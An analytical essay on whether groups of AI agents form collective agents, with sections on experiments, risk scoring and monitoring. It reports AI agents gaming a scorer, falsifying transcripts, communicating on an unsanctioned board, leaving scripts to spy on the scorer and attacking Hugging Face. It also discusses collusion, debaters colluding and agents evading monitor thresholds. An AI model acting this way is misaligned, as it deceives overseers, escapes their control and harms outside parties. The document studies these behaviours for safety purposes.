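Agents with exactly the same goal do not automatically form a collective agent. Jørgensen and colleagues show this with a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they both choose 0, 2 if they both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 and 1, but two separate agents can get stuck at 0 and 0 because neither can do better by switching alone. The single-agent model leaves out this second solution, so it is not a valid abstraction.

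The result changes if each agent chooses as though the other will adapt to its choice, and is right about what the other wants. Both then choose 1, and the pair counts as one agent. So whether the two agents form a collective agent can depend on how they reason, even if their payoffs stay the same. This could matter particularly for AI systems, because they may be dealing with copies of themselves or be able to inspect one another's internal settings.

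Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result, Proposition 16, that rules out collective agency in some cases. Suppose that a high-level model is a strong abstraction of a low-level one, and consider a decision-maker in the high-level model. It is *not* a non-trivial agent if two conditions hold:

- The translation preserves every distinction among the variables that directly influence its decision.
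- Each of the low-level mechanisms that correspond to it is independent, meaning that it stays the same however the other mechanisms change.

Roughly, parts that never change their policies cannot make up a whole that changes its policy. The proof compares any two situations in the high-level model. Because the abstraction is strong, some low-level change produces each situation. The parts follow the same policies in both, and the translation keeps all the information that influences the decision, so the whole must also follow the same policy in both.

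The moderation bots adapt to one another, so the proposition doesn't rule out collective agency among them. It would be more useful for a group of fixed programs, provided that the high-level model kept the distinctions that the programs can make. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like this could help check AI debate, a safety method in which AI systems argue against each other and which may fail if the debaters secretly work together. They describe the proposition as a first example and don't yet have a general theory of when collective agency emerges.

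### Five countries and a thousand citizens

An abstraction can also be approximate, so we can ask *how well* a group fits the single-agent description. Jørgensen and colleagues did this in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is aq − bq² − dQ², where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country, Q is the world total, and a, b and d vary between citizens. Citizens therefore benefit from some pollution at home but are harmed by the world total.

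In the high-level model, each country is a single agent with a utility function of the same form. The researchers lowered the citizens' taste for pollution by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might do. They trained a neural network to translate these changes into changes in each country's utility function, using 1,000 sets of changes for training and 500 others for testing. They compared it with a baseline that always predicts the pollution levels from before any change.

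They tested three ways of voting. In Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, citizens report their preferences, payments give them a reason to report honestly, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility for its citizens. In median voting, the middle vote wins. Under a random dictator, one randomly chosen citizen decides for the country.

| Voting method | Average error of the baseline | Average error when countries are agents | Difference from the baseline |
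|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9.3% higher |

These are errors in predicted pollution, summed over the five countries. They measure how well treating each country as an agent with this kind of utility function predicts the effect of changing citizens' preferences.

The result for Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting is the least surprising. The sum of the citizens' utility functions has the same form as the individual functions, so Jørgensen and colleagues knew in advance that the high-level model was exact. The remaining error comes from estimation. Median voting is a better test because nothing guaranteed that a country's median vote would look like the choice of a single rational agent.

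The random dictator scores poorly because the model has no information about whom the lot will pick. Once the lot has picked a dictator, the country does exactly what one rational agent with that dictator's preferences would do. A low score can therefore mean either that a group has no goal or that its goal keeps changing.

The simulation does not show whether we need to attribute goals to the countries to explain what they do. The baseline is easy to beat because it ignores changes in citizens' preferences. A fairer baseline would predict pollution directly from those preferences, without attributing goals to countries. If it did just as well, the collective goals would still be convenient, which is enough for Hammond and colleagues' standard but not for List's. The researchers also decided in advance which citizens belonged to which country, whereas an inspector may not know which bots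 form a group. They present the simulation as a proof of concept, not a realistic model of politics, and it does not test whether collective agents do more harm.

### One system, two descriptions

Jørgensen and colleagues cite the Cooperative AI Foundation's report when they warn that simple AI systems might form a "super-agent", but they do not discuss whether collective agency belongs among the report's risk factors. Their mathematics suggests an answer to the question about causes, though they do not draw that inference themselves.

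The low-level model of the actor-critic system contains the actor and the critic but no third agent that pursues the actual reward. That agent appears only in the high-level model, which leaves out the critic, so neither model shows the collective agent acting alongside its parts. Because both models describe the same system, adding the collective agent to the actor and critic as a separate cause would count some of the same causes twice.

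The collective agent can still be a cause *within* the high-level model. In the high-level model of the voting simulation, for example, countries' choices cause pollution. An assessor who describes the moderation bots as a single agent can likewise say that its goal tilts the feed. But if she also lists the links between the bots as a separate cause of the same tilt, she has combined two models of the same events.

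This inference depends partly on the kind of model Jørgensen and colleagues chose. They suggest that future work could move their theory into a framework that deals more naturally with mechanisms that are not independent, and such a framework might represent both levels together. But if the bots and their links fix the group's goal, then in any framework the goal cannot change unless at least one bot or link changes too.

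The inference also covers only what makes up a group at a given time. The models describe agents whose policies have already settled into a solution, and Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that the models are not well suited to studying how agents learn or policies that keep cycling. The models therefore leave open how selection might produce a collective agent over time, and what that agent might later cause.

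## Do experiments and incidents separate collective agency from the other factors?

Even if a collective agent and its parts are the same system under two descriptions, "collective agency" could still be worth listing separately if an assessor can detect it independently of the other factors. If she could detect it only by finding dense links between agents, or training that taught them to cooperate, recording the links and the training would be enough.

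In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents. Researchers have since run experiments on groups of language models. In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing also took part in a break-in at another company, although nobody had asked them to. The experiments show fairly convincingly that groups can have properties their members lack, but they show much less about whether those properties include goals. The July incident comes closer to an example of collective agency, although the members probably had the group's goal too.

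### Ten agents and a hidden number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, gave groups of language models a guessing game in which each agent names a whole number and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents don't know how many others are playing or what the others guess. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, they overshoot, then all cut back too far, and the total swings back and forth. They do better if some agents make large corrections while others keep their numbers the same.

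The main experiment ran 200 groups of ten copies of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, under each of three sets of instructions. The first set contained only the rules. The second added a persona for each agent, with an occupation, a personality and personal values. The third kept the personas and added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

Riedl looked for "synergy", which is information that several agents carry jointly but not individually. Suppose two moderation bots each hide or show posts at random, except that they always agree in odd rounds and disagree in even ones. Knowing what one bot just did tells an observer nothing about whether the two will agree next time. Knowing whether they agreed just now tells her everything. One of Riedl's tests turns this into a score:

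*score = information that the group's present state gives about its next state − the sum of the information that each agent's present behaviour gives about it*

Measured in bits, the two bots score 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. If ten bots always act alike, any one of them is enough to predict the group's next state, and they score 1 − 10 = −9. Copies that merely behave alike therefore lower the score, so the shared model is an unlikely explanation for a positive result on this test. In the guessing game, the group's state is the gap between its total and the target.

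As a control, Riedl compared the real scores with scores from shuffled data. One shuffle mixed up which agent made which guess. Another shifted each agent's guesses in time, which preserved the agent's own pattern but broke its alignment with the others. He also removed time trends, since agents that all improve at the same rate might otherwise look coordinated.

The median score was above zero under all three sets of instructions, which is reasonable evidence that the guesses were linked in ways the individual agents don't explain. But the effect is hard to see in any one group. When Riedl tested each group against shuffled data, only about 3.5% had a p-value below 0.05, and chance alone would normally produce about 5%. The strong result comes from pooling hundreds of groups. An assessor usually assesses one system at a time, so a test that works only on a large pool would not help much.

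The score also provides little evidence about purpose. The evidence for synergy was strongest in the groups that had only the rules (p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶) and weakest in the groups whose agents thought about each other (p = 0.02), even though these behaved most like teams. Their agents settled into more distinct roles, and any three of them together usually gave some information about the group's next error, whereas three agents together in the other groups typically gave none. Synergy can evidently occur in a group that oscillates without making progress, which would come under destabilising dynamics on Hammond and colleagues' list.

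The groups that looked more like teams did not win more often, as success rates did not differ significantly between the three sets of instructions. However, Riedl found that groups with both synergy and substantial overlap between agents were more successful, though neither predicted success on its own. This is plausible because a team needs its members to do different things and agree on a goal. He cautions that the link with performance is hard to establish because synergy and overlap tend to develop alongside success.

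The experiment contains no emergent goal, because the rules gave every agent the aim of hitting the target number. It probably contains no emergent capability either. A single agent with the same feedback could find the number by repeatedly halving the range, and Riedl says he does not claim that a group does better than one agent. So a group can pass a careful test for emergence without having emergent goals or emergent capabilities, the two things Hammond and colleagues mean by emergent agency.

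Riedl does separate a cause from its effect on the group. He assigned the instructions at random, so the instruction to think about others, added to the personas, explains why those groups became more predictable as wholes. An assessor could record that instruction as a risk factor without mentioning agency. The shared model might matter too. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 have an unusual advantage in predicting one another, because each can do so by working out what it would do itself. Testing groups that mix models from different developers would show how much the effect depends on this advantage.

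Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 gave broadly similar results, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to escape the swings. He attributes the failure to that model's weaker ability to reason about other agents. If he is right, whether agents can form a coordinated group depends partly on their individual capability, so an assessor would also need to control for that.

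*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that researchers should run tests of this kind before they claim that a group of agents is more than the sum of its parts. This is good advice, but a group can pass such tests even when there is no reason to explain its behavior by a goal, as the two bots that agree in odd rounds would.

### Conventions, cartels and committees

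Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, studied how language models come to share a habit. Two agents at a time chose a name from a list and earned a reward if their choices matched. The agents remembered only their own recent encounters and nobody directed them, yet the population settled on a single name. Some populations also favoured particular names although the agents showed no such bias individually. A minority of agents that always used a different name could eventually get the rest to adopt it.

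The comparison with individual agents rules out the simplest explanation for the bias, that every copy of the model preferred the same name from the start. But the bias could still arise without a collective goal. A model may react to its recent successes in a way that slightly favors one name, and repeated encounters could magnify a tilt too small to notice in a first choice. That would be a network effect in Hammond and colleagues' sense. The convention itself doesn't require a collective goal either. Once most agents use a name, each of them does worse by using another, just as each driver has good reason to keep to the side of the road that everyone else uses.

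In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for failures in 15 kinds of simulated situation, including markets, queues for computing power and committees. They fixed each simulation's rules and its indicator of failure in advance, and ran each condition several times. Between conditions, they kept the agents' roles, prompts and objectives the same and changed only features of the interaction, such as who could talk to whom, which agent counted as an authority, or how much a particular move cost.

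In one simulation, several agents compete for a small supply of cheap computing time and can pay a fee to guarantee their place in the queue. The researchers varied the fee to see when a few agents monopolised the cheap supply, and found that two agents sometimes tacitly helped each other through the queue faster while delaying everyone else. Sellers in a simulated market drifted into high prices without an explicit channel for agreeing on them, and warnings against collusion often failed when collusion was still profitable. In the committee experiments, a majority could gradually win over a moderator who initially opposed it.

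This design is better than Riedl's for comparing different causes. If monopolies become rarer when the fee goes up and nothing else changes, the fee is the cause. However, it is hard to vary incentives while keeping objectives entirely fixed, since a higher fee changes what each agent stands to gain. An agent alone in the queue might respond to the fee in much the same way, so some of the effects might have less to do with interaction than they appear to.

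Huang and colleagues call a risk emergent if nobody could predict it from any single agent in isolation. This definition covers far more than emergent agency, and they explain the failures they describe without a collective goal. The sellers keep prices high because each seller profits. The committee members go wrong because they give too much weight to the majority or to whoever seems to be in charge. Their formal model includes an objective for the whole system, but this is what the system ought to achieve, and the failures are departures from it. To find a collective goal, they would have to look for an objective that neither the designers nor the members had, and then check whether it predicted the group's behaviour, much as Jørgensen and colleagues checked whether voters' countries behaved like agents.

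They also note that the failures closely resemble those of human organisations. The agents may therefore have learned to collude and conform from human writing, in which case at least part of the cause would belong under selection pressures. Comparisons that change only how the agents interact can't settle this, because the models' training stays the same.

### What OpenAI's agents did

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit known software vulnerabilities. It launched tens of thousands of agents, gave each its own task, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. The test's creators estimated that about 30–40% of the tasks were impossible to do in the required way, which nobody had intended. Some of the agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages where other agents would find them.

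METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board from July 8 to 13. About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for six days. They analysed the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

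The attack grew out of the agents' earlier effort to convince the automated scorer that they had solved tasks they could not solve. They had already worked out the answers the scorer would accept, but they believed it would also check their transcripts for the right method. They hoped that material at Hugging Face would reveal how the scorer worked. In fact, OpenAI's version of the test did not check transcripts this way. Without their mistaken belief, the agents could probably have cheated successfully within hours and would have had no need to attack anyone.

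The agents coordinated extensively. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had taken on work that originated with it. Agents often delegated parts of their assignments to others. They also developed rules for shared resources that let an agent claim ownership of something, ask others to hold off, or veto a proposal. In one case an agent asked permission to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent complied. The rules did not always work. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none arrived.

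METR used an AI system to classify the reasons 100 agents gave for joining the attack during the attack's busiest hour of recruitment, and an agent could have more than one reason.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the agent's task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
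| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software that the agent had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping peers or strengthening the group | 21 |

The primary motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 of the 100, and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely. More generally, it delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, and it warns that the summaries might exaggerate how well the agents coordinated. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, although the cases METR found were small and obvious tests. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than any account of what the agents were thinking.

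### An ability that no single agent had

The incident is good evidence of an emergent capability. OpenAI shut each agent down once it had submitted its work, and the scorer ran only afterwards, so an agent working alone could never observe the scorer and use what it learned. In a group, one agent could submit its work and leave behind a script that reported to the board when the scorer ran, and the agents still running could read the report. At least one such attempt revealed part of the command that started the scorer.

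This required some agents to risk failing their own tasks for information that only others could use. METR judges that the group did several things that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone. It notes that the group never found a general way to fool the scorer during those days, and that some of the coordination may have been a distraction.

For capabilities, the incident supplies the example that Hammond and colleagues lacked. It also meets the three conditions that Reid and colleagues associate with collective agency, since the agents changed their shared environment, many of them ran for days, and they developed norms. But all three conditions were present together, so the incident can't show which mattered most. One company also owned every agent, whereas Reid and colleagues list this kind of failure only for open environments where nobody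 is in charge.

### One agent, many copies, a network or a habit?

It is harder to establish whether the group also had a goal of its own. At least four descriptions fit some of the facts: the group was a collective agent, it was many copies of one model with the same aim, ideas spread through a network, and training had encouraged this kind of behaviour. Some of them could be true together, but they lead to different expectations.

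Copies with a shared aim would explain much of the agents' behavior. About 95% of the agents were instances of a single internal research model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. They had similar tasks and the same mistaken belief about the scorer. Agents often understood messages that seem much too short for an outsider to understand. METR suggests this may be because they were the same or similar models doing similar work. Two agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart.

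But the board clearly made some difference, which would be unexpected if this were the whole explanation. The first mailbox attracted no messages, but agents did use the second. A later agent looked at a mailbox based on the same idea, reasoned that it was convenient and set up its own. On the morning of July 11, one agent found a promising lead at Hugging Face and posted it. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. There is strong evidence that particular ideas spread through the board, because METR could match messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

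The board's overall effect is less clear because METR analysed only agents that had used it at some point. The natural comparison is with agents that had the same model and equally impossible tasks but never found the board. If many of those had also targeted Hugging Face, more of the behaviour would be attributable to the shared model and less to the network.

Training might explain why there was a message board. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI dates the first note between agents to May 12, when an agent in a training run could not find a file it needed and left a request for it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began to add their own. According to OpenAI, the internal model behind most of the July activity came from training runs that began in May and June, and it was in training while a message board existed. OpenAI also deliberately allowed agents to delegate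 work to one another in some training samples, so the model may have learned to take assignments from other agents.

The strongest evidence for a learned habit is that new boards appeared after the first was lost. On July 6, OpenAI replaced the service that the agents had been using, which erased their messages. It restarted the tests the next day, and by July 8 the agents had created new boards by other means. The messages were gone and the agents were new, but the model was the same. The recurrence is therefore better evidence for a disposition that each agent brought with it than for a group that persisted and repaired itself, as the moderation bots might do if their tilt returned after every repair.

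This evidence is still only circumstantial. A model can train alongside a message board without being rewarded for using it, and OpenAI has not published enough about the training to show whether these models were. METR's investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI*, a news report on the incident, the company blamed cheating to obtain rewards, persistence on tasks that seem impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. The first two are plausibly products of training, and the last is a network effect. None of the four is a goal that the group had but its individual agents lacked.

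There is still a fair case that the board was a collective agent by Hammond and colleagues' predictive standard. Someone who treated the board as a single agent trying to fool the scorer could have predicted quite a lot, including that a lead on the scorer would pull agents away from other projects. The purpose also outlasted the involvement of particular agents. When the board's founder met a new agent with the same task and far more computing budget left, the founder handed over its notes and the new agent took charge of the research.

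The sacrifices are weaker evidence of collective agency than they look. Many of the agents that took risks for the group thought the scorer would fail them anyway because they had already seen the answer illegitimately. One reasoned that its utility was "maybe already near zero", so it gave up little by volunteering. The agent that first proposed leaving a script behind for the scorer removed its own before submitting, because it judged the danger to its task too great for the likely benefit. Some agents did seem willing to harm their own interests to help their peers. But wanting to help the group is still an individual's goal, and individuals can share that goal without the group being an agent.

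The group's aim was also not emergent in the required sense. Nearly all the agents in METR's sample wanted to understand the scorer, and they stated their reasons. Each agent began with only its own task, so the closest thing to a new goal was finding a method of cheating that would work for everyone. But individual agents explicitly adopted that goal and reasoned about it, so it was not held only by the group. For the same reason, the incident gives little support to a collective agent on List's stricter standard. Once we know what the individual agents wanted and what they read on the board, a separate group goal seems convenient for describing the attack but not indispensable.

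An accident provided a partial test. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including all 11 METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators of the attack. Activity at Hugging Face then fell sharply. If the remaining agents had replaced the coordinators and continued, that would have been a reason to attribute the goal to the group. If they had carried on individually, the coordinators would have mattered less than they seemed to. But the accident also removed many ordinary participants, and the attack had produced little information about the scorer by then, so activity was likely to drop under any of the four descriptions. On July 13, a new coordinator emerged and some of the remaining agents turned to a different project.

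A deliberate experiment could separate these factors better than the incident does. Researchers could give the same impossible tasks to agents with and without a board, mix models with different training, and remove only the coordinators from some groups. They could then test whether treating each group as one agent or as many communicating agents better predicts what it does next. This would be hard to do with the model that drove the incident, because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted it and bars even its own researchers from using it.

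## What difference does the classification make to scoring, testing and control?

Suppose an assessor finds dense links between agents, and then finds that the group acts as if it had a goal. She has to decide whether to count these findings as two reasons for concern or one. Her decision changes the rating she gives, and may also change what she tests and who has to act on the result.

### How risk factors combine

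Most psychiatric disorders have many known risk factors. Kraemer and colleagues (2001) argue in *How Do Risk Factors Work Together?* that counting or scoring these factors does little to explain or prevent a disorder. They call something a risk factor if it comes before an outcome and is associated with it, and a *causal* risk factor only if changing it changes the outcome. To classify two risk factors, A and B, a researcher asks which came first, whether they are correlated, and whether A, B or a combination of them best predicts the outcome.

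| Relation | Which comes first? | Correlated? | Best predictor | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are independent | Neither | No | Both | Sex and ethnicity, for obesity |
| A and B overlap | Neither | Yes | Both | Scores on two depression scales, for attempted suicide |
| B is a proxy for A | Neither, or A | Yes | A alone | Physical abuse (B) and inadequate parenting in general (A), for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder |
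| B mediates A | A | Yes | B alone, or both | HIV infection (B) and intravenous drug use (A), for AIDS |
| A moderates B | A | No | Both | Sex (A) and early puberty (B), for panic disorder |

Kraemer and colleagues advise researchers to set proxies aside and to combine overlapping factors into one measure. *Epidemiological Methods*, a later account of the scheme, gives birth weight and length of pregnancy as an example of overlapping factors, since both reflect how mature the baby was at birth.

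Dense links and collective agency can hardly be independent, because agents need some kind of link to act together. If earlier links helped produce the agency, it mediates their effect on harm. Present links are part of what makes up the agency, so neither comes first. These links are probably a proxy, because Kraemer and colleagues treat a component of a broader risk factor as one. Links can also do harm separately, for example by spreading one bot's mistake to the others, and then the agency mediates only part of their effect.

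### An invented example

A hypothetical example shows how a score can go wrong. Suppose collective agency arises in 40% of densely linked deployments and 10% of others. Suppose also that harm occurs in 30% of deployments with collective agency and 5% of those without it, regardless of how densely they are linked.

| Deployments | With collective agency | Harmful cases among them | Without collective agency | Harmful cases among them | All harmful cases |
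|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 densely linked | 400 | 120 | 600 | 30 | 150 (15%) |
| 1,000 others | 100 | 30 | 900 | 45 | 75 (7.5%) |

Dense links double the risk, from 7.5% to 15%, and collective agency multiplies it by six, from 5% to 30%. Suppose a checklist starts from the 5% risk of a deployment with neither feature, then multiplies by two for dense links and by six for collective agency. It gives a risk of 60% for a deployment with both, when the true figure is 30%, and 10% for a densely linked deployment without collective agency, when the true figure is 5%.

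This is a mistake because dense links double the risk only by making collective agency more common. Once the assessor knows whether the group has collective agency, knowing about the links doesn't change the risk estimate. If she knows only about the links, the right estimate is 15% when they are dense and 7.5% otherwise. If she knows about the agency, it is 30% when the group has it and 5% when it doesn't.

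Multiplying can also make a risk look too small. Kraemer and colleagues imagine a disorder that affects 99% of people who have both a certain gene and a toxic environment, and 5% of everyone else. A fifth of the population has the gene and a tenth lives in the toxic environment. A researcher who studied only the gene would find that it raised the risk from 5% to 14.4%, and one who studied only the environment would find a rise from 5% to 23.8%. A checklist that multiplied these two effects would predict about 69% for someone with both, instead of 99%. Groups of AI agents might follow this pattern if, say, a collective goal did harm only where the agents could spend money.

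So far the example assumes that the assessor can tell whether a group has collective agency. No test yet does this reliably for a single system, so the links are still worth recording. Suppose her test is right 80% of the time, whether or not the group has collective agency. After a positive result, the chance that the group has it is about 73% if the agents are densely linked but only 31% if they aren't. The risk of harm is then about 23% with dense links and 13% without them. The links still affect harm only through agency, but they help her judge whether to believe the test.

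Hammond and colleagues never proposed a score. They write that the seven factors "can underpin" the failures, and they give no weights and no rule for combining them. If someone uses the list as a set of prompts, it matters little that two prompts lead to the same finding. It becomes a problem when someone turns the prompts into numbers, and there will be demand for that. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) want insurers to base premiums on an agent's assessed risk. An insurer that took its rating factors straight from the list could easily charge twice for the same danger.

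### Testing agents alone and together

An assessor could test each agent, inspect the conditions the agents work in, or test the group. Inspecting the conditions takes little effort, because the design often shows whose output each agent reads. But she can learn from this only whether collective agency is more or less likely. Testing each agent alone can miss collective agency. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance* therefore recommends that evaluations in a sandbox, a closed test environment, assess several interacting agents and not just individual responses.

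A group's score can differ sharply from its members' scores. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) show this in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* with an example of two self-driving cars. Each car can take the motorway, worth 6 to it, or a beach road, worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. The motorway is better for a car whatever the other does, so two competent cars both take it and get 3 each. The pair would do better if one took the beach road, because they would then get 6 and 2, an average of 4.

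Sourbut and colleagues score four things separately:

- **Individual alignment:** how closely an agent's preferences match those of the person it acts for.
- **Individual capability:** how near the agent comes to the best result it could get, given what the others do.
- **Collective alignment:** how similar the agents' preferences are to one another.
- **Collective capability:** how far the agents, by working together, avoid the losses that come from each pursuing its own interest.

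When every agent is individually fully capable, the collective capability score δ satisfies

*average payoff the agents achieve = N + δ × (B − N)*

where B is the best average payoff possible and N is the average in the worst stable outcome, meaning one in which no agent gains by switching alone. For the cars, N is 3 and B is 4. The pair scores 0 if both take the motorway and 1 if they split up.

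Sourbut and colleagues prove that for any fixed values of three of the measures, there is a game in which the fourth has any chosen value from 0 to 1. A tester therefore can't work out the group's scores from its members' scores alone. But the proof doesn't show how common such games are. In real deployments, capable agents might nearly always cooperate well, and then the scores would be correlated, like the links and the agency in the invented example.

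They also generated random games and varied one measure at a time while holding the others at 0.9. The people the agents represented did better as each measure rose. Estimating the measures from limited data was harder, especially for capabilities. A tester has to observe the agents alone and together, because a car that takes the beach road to leave the motorway free may look like a car that can't find the better route. For the moderation bots, this would mean running each one on its own copy of the feed, then all of them on a shared copy, and comparing the results.

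This framework does not quite measure emergent agency, because it takes each agent's preferences as given and has no score for a goal that belongs only to the group. A high collective score can also coexist with harm to people outside the group. Two pricing bots that learned to collude would benefit their owners and score higher for collective capability, but the score would not count the customers who paid higher prices. Similarly, collective alignment only means that the agents agree with one another.

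To cover emergent agency, an assessor could keep one sheet for the group and another for its causes. Here is an invented record for ten moderation bots in July.

| Sheet | Entry | What the assessor records |
|---|---|---|
| Group | Members | The ten bots that share the merged feed |
| Group | Behaviour alone | Each bot does its job, and no feed tilts |
| Group | Behaviour together | The shared feed tilts within a week |
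| Group | Goal | Assuming that the group wants to move opinion predicts its response to three repairs out of four; describing the bots separately predicts one |
| Group | Control | Engineers can still switch off all ten at once |
| Causes | Links | The feeds merged in March, and the bots still react to one another's choices |
| Causes | Selection | From March to May the owner replaced bots that lowered engagement |
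| Causes | Shared model | Eight bots run on the same model |

She would base the rating on the group sheet. The causes sheet would help her forecast whether the group will change and tell the engineers what they could alter, but she wouldn't count it as a further danger in the rating. But until someone has run the bots together, she has only the causes sheet, so she has to base the rating on that, as with the 15% in the invented example. If the entry on the group's goal is doubtful, she can use the causes to decide how much to trust it.

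A record like this would work whether a taxonomy classified emergent agency as a risk factor or a failure, unless the taxonomy led her to add everything up on one sheet.

### Prevention or recovery?

Hammond and colleagues expect measures against emergent agency to overlap with those against network effects, collusion and undesirable selection. An owner can therefore start on these shared measures, such as limiting how many bots react to one another, before anyone has settled how to classify emergent agency.

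The overlap isn't complete, though. If the percentages in the invented example reflect real causes, an owner who thins out dense links cuts the risk from 15% to 7.5%. Of the remaining 7.5 percentage points, 2.5 come from collective agency that arises without dense links. An owner who kept the dense links but somehow prevented collective agency would cut the risk further, to 5%. Kraemer and colleagues warn that treating only one step in a causal chain may achieve little, and that treating each step in turn may work when that fails.

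Whether a control works also depends on when it is applied. Separating the moderation bots' feeds in April might stop a collective agent from forming. Doing so in July would still help if the shared feed is part of what holds the group together, but it could be too late if the bots have since learned habits that keep them working towards the same end. The causes sheet should therefore record whether a condition still operates or only helped to produce the present group.

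The choice between "risk factor" and "failure" most clearly affects when an owner must act. Reid and colleagues distinguish prevention controls, which remove a risk factor or stop it from leading to a failure, from recovery controls, which detect a failure under way and limit the damage. Suppose an inspector finds that the moderation bots are pursuing a collective goal, and the owner breaks up the group before any user's opinion has changed. The same intervention counts as prevention if the group's agency is a risk factor and as recovery if it is a failure.

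The owner of a system with a risk factor may reasonably decide to do nothing yet, whereas a failure calls for some response. The difference is only one of emphasis, since Reid and colleagues let organisations accept a higher rate of failure where the potential harm is minor. Still, people often follow the prompts on a form. A prompt to respond is probably safer for a group with an unwanted goal, but it would produce many pointless alarms for a team of coding agents that can merely do more together than apart.

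### Watching the whole population

Some ordinary controls depend on somebody knowing which agents belong together. Reid and colleagues suggest hard limits on how fast agents act, how many resources they use and how often they use their tools. An owner can set these limits for each agent, or for a set of agents under one coordinating program. An unplanned group has no such program, so every member could stay within its own limit while the group did far more than any limit was meant to allow.

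Monitoring each agent more closely wouldn't solve this. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI at the Athens Roundtable 2025* calls for monitoring groups as well as individual agents, especially for diffuse incidents with no single, obvious point of failure. A company can do this for agents it owns. On the open internet, it can decide which outside agents its own agents deal with, and distrust the tools and messages they supply, but it can't see the whole population of agents. That would take shared infrastructure, such as registries that identify agents, and Reid and colleagues describe this infrastructure as "largely immature". They conclude that most failures in open environments are beyond the control of any single organisation.

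Tomašev and colleagues make the most detailed proposal for monitoring a collective. They think artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each lack some of the necessary skills. In their small-scale example, one agent coordinates a financial report, a second finds the news and company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth analyses the trends. None could produce the report alone. If AGI arrived this way, there might be no single system to test and no clear moment of arrival. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want people to govern the collective as well as make each agent safe.

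Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents trade services in a controlled market whose operators record every exchange. The records form an interaction graph, in which each point is an agent and each line joins two agents that have dealt with each other. Monitoring software would search the graph for what they call an "intelligence core", a cluster of agents that keep exchanging a lot of information. It would also look for sudden jumps in the problems the collective can solve, particularly when the agents are gathering resources and coordinating more closely.

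If the software found such a pattern, automatic circuit breakers could respond in stages, from raising transaction fees or slowing down one part of the market to pausing all non-essential activity. Operators would keep some trigger conditions secret and change them over time, because capable agents would probably learn to stay just below a known threshold.

The graph's great advantage is that an assessor can use it to notice a group without first knowing what the group wants. But it mostly measures links, which is a weakness in a test for collective agency. A company's payroll agents would form a dense, stable cluster even if they were harmless. An assessor who recorded that cluster both as a network effect and as a sign of agency would again be counting one thing twice. A jump in ability is better evidence because it concerns what the group can do, but it wouldn't reveal a new goal. Someone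 would have to test separately whether attributing a goal to the cluster helped predict its behaviour.

A graph also shows only the exchanges that its makers can observe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 used a message board that nobody had approved, so a graph of approved channels would have missed those exchanges. Moderation bots could influence one another by changing the feed, without exchanging any messages. Tomašev and colleagues would reduce this problem by closing off the market and guarding every channel in or out. But they admit that the market is valuable because it affects the outside world, and every channel that lets it do so could let a dangerous capability out.

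The design therefore suits a marketplace with an operator much better than the open internet. Even there, how well it works depends on who controls the monitors. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the collective itself, might capture the central infrastructure and switch off its safeguards or use them as weapons. They also say many of their measures still need to be developed.

### Who answers for a group that nobody deployed?

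One company deployed all the moderation bots, so it can be held responsible for what they do together. It could have tested them as a group, and it can switch them off. Assigning responsibility, testing the group and shutting it down are all much harder when the group forms from agents with a thousand owners, none of whom chose the other members.

Tomašev and colleagues would give every agent a permanent, unforgeable identity tied to its legal owner, and would extend the owner's responsibility to any agents the agent helps create. But agents are harder to track than people. In an account of a workshop on agent identity, AI Frontiers points out that agents can split into different versions, exist as identical copies or merge with others, so an identity system would have to record their ancestry.

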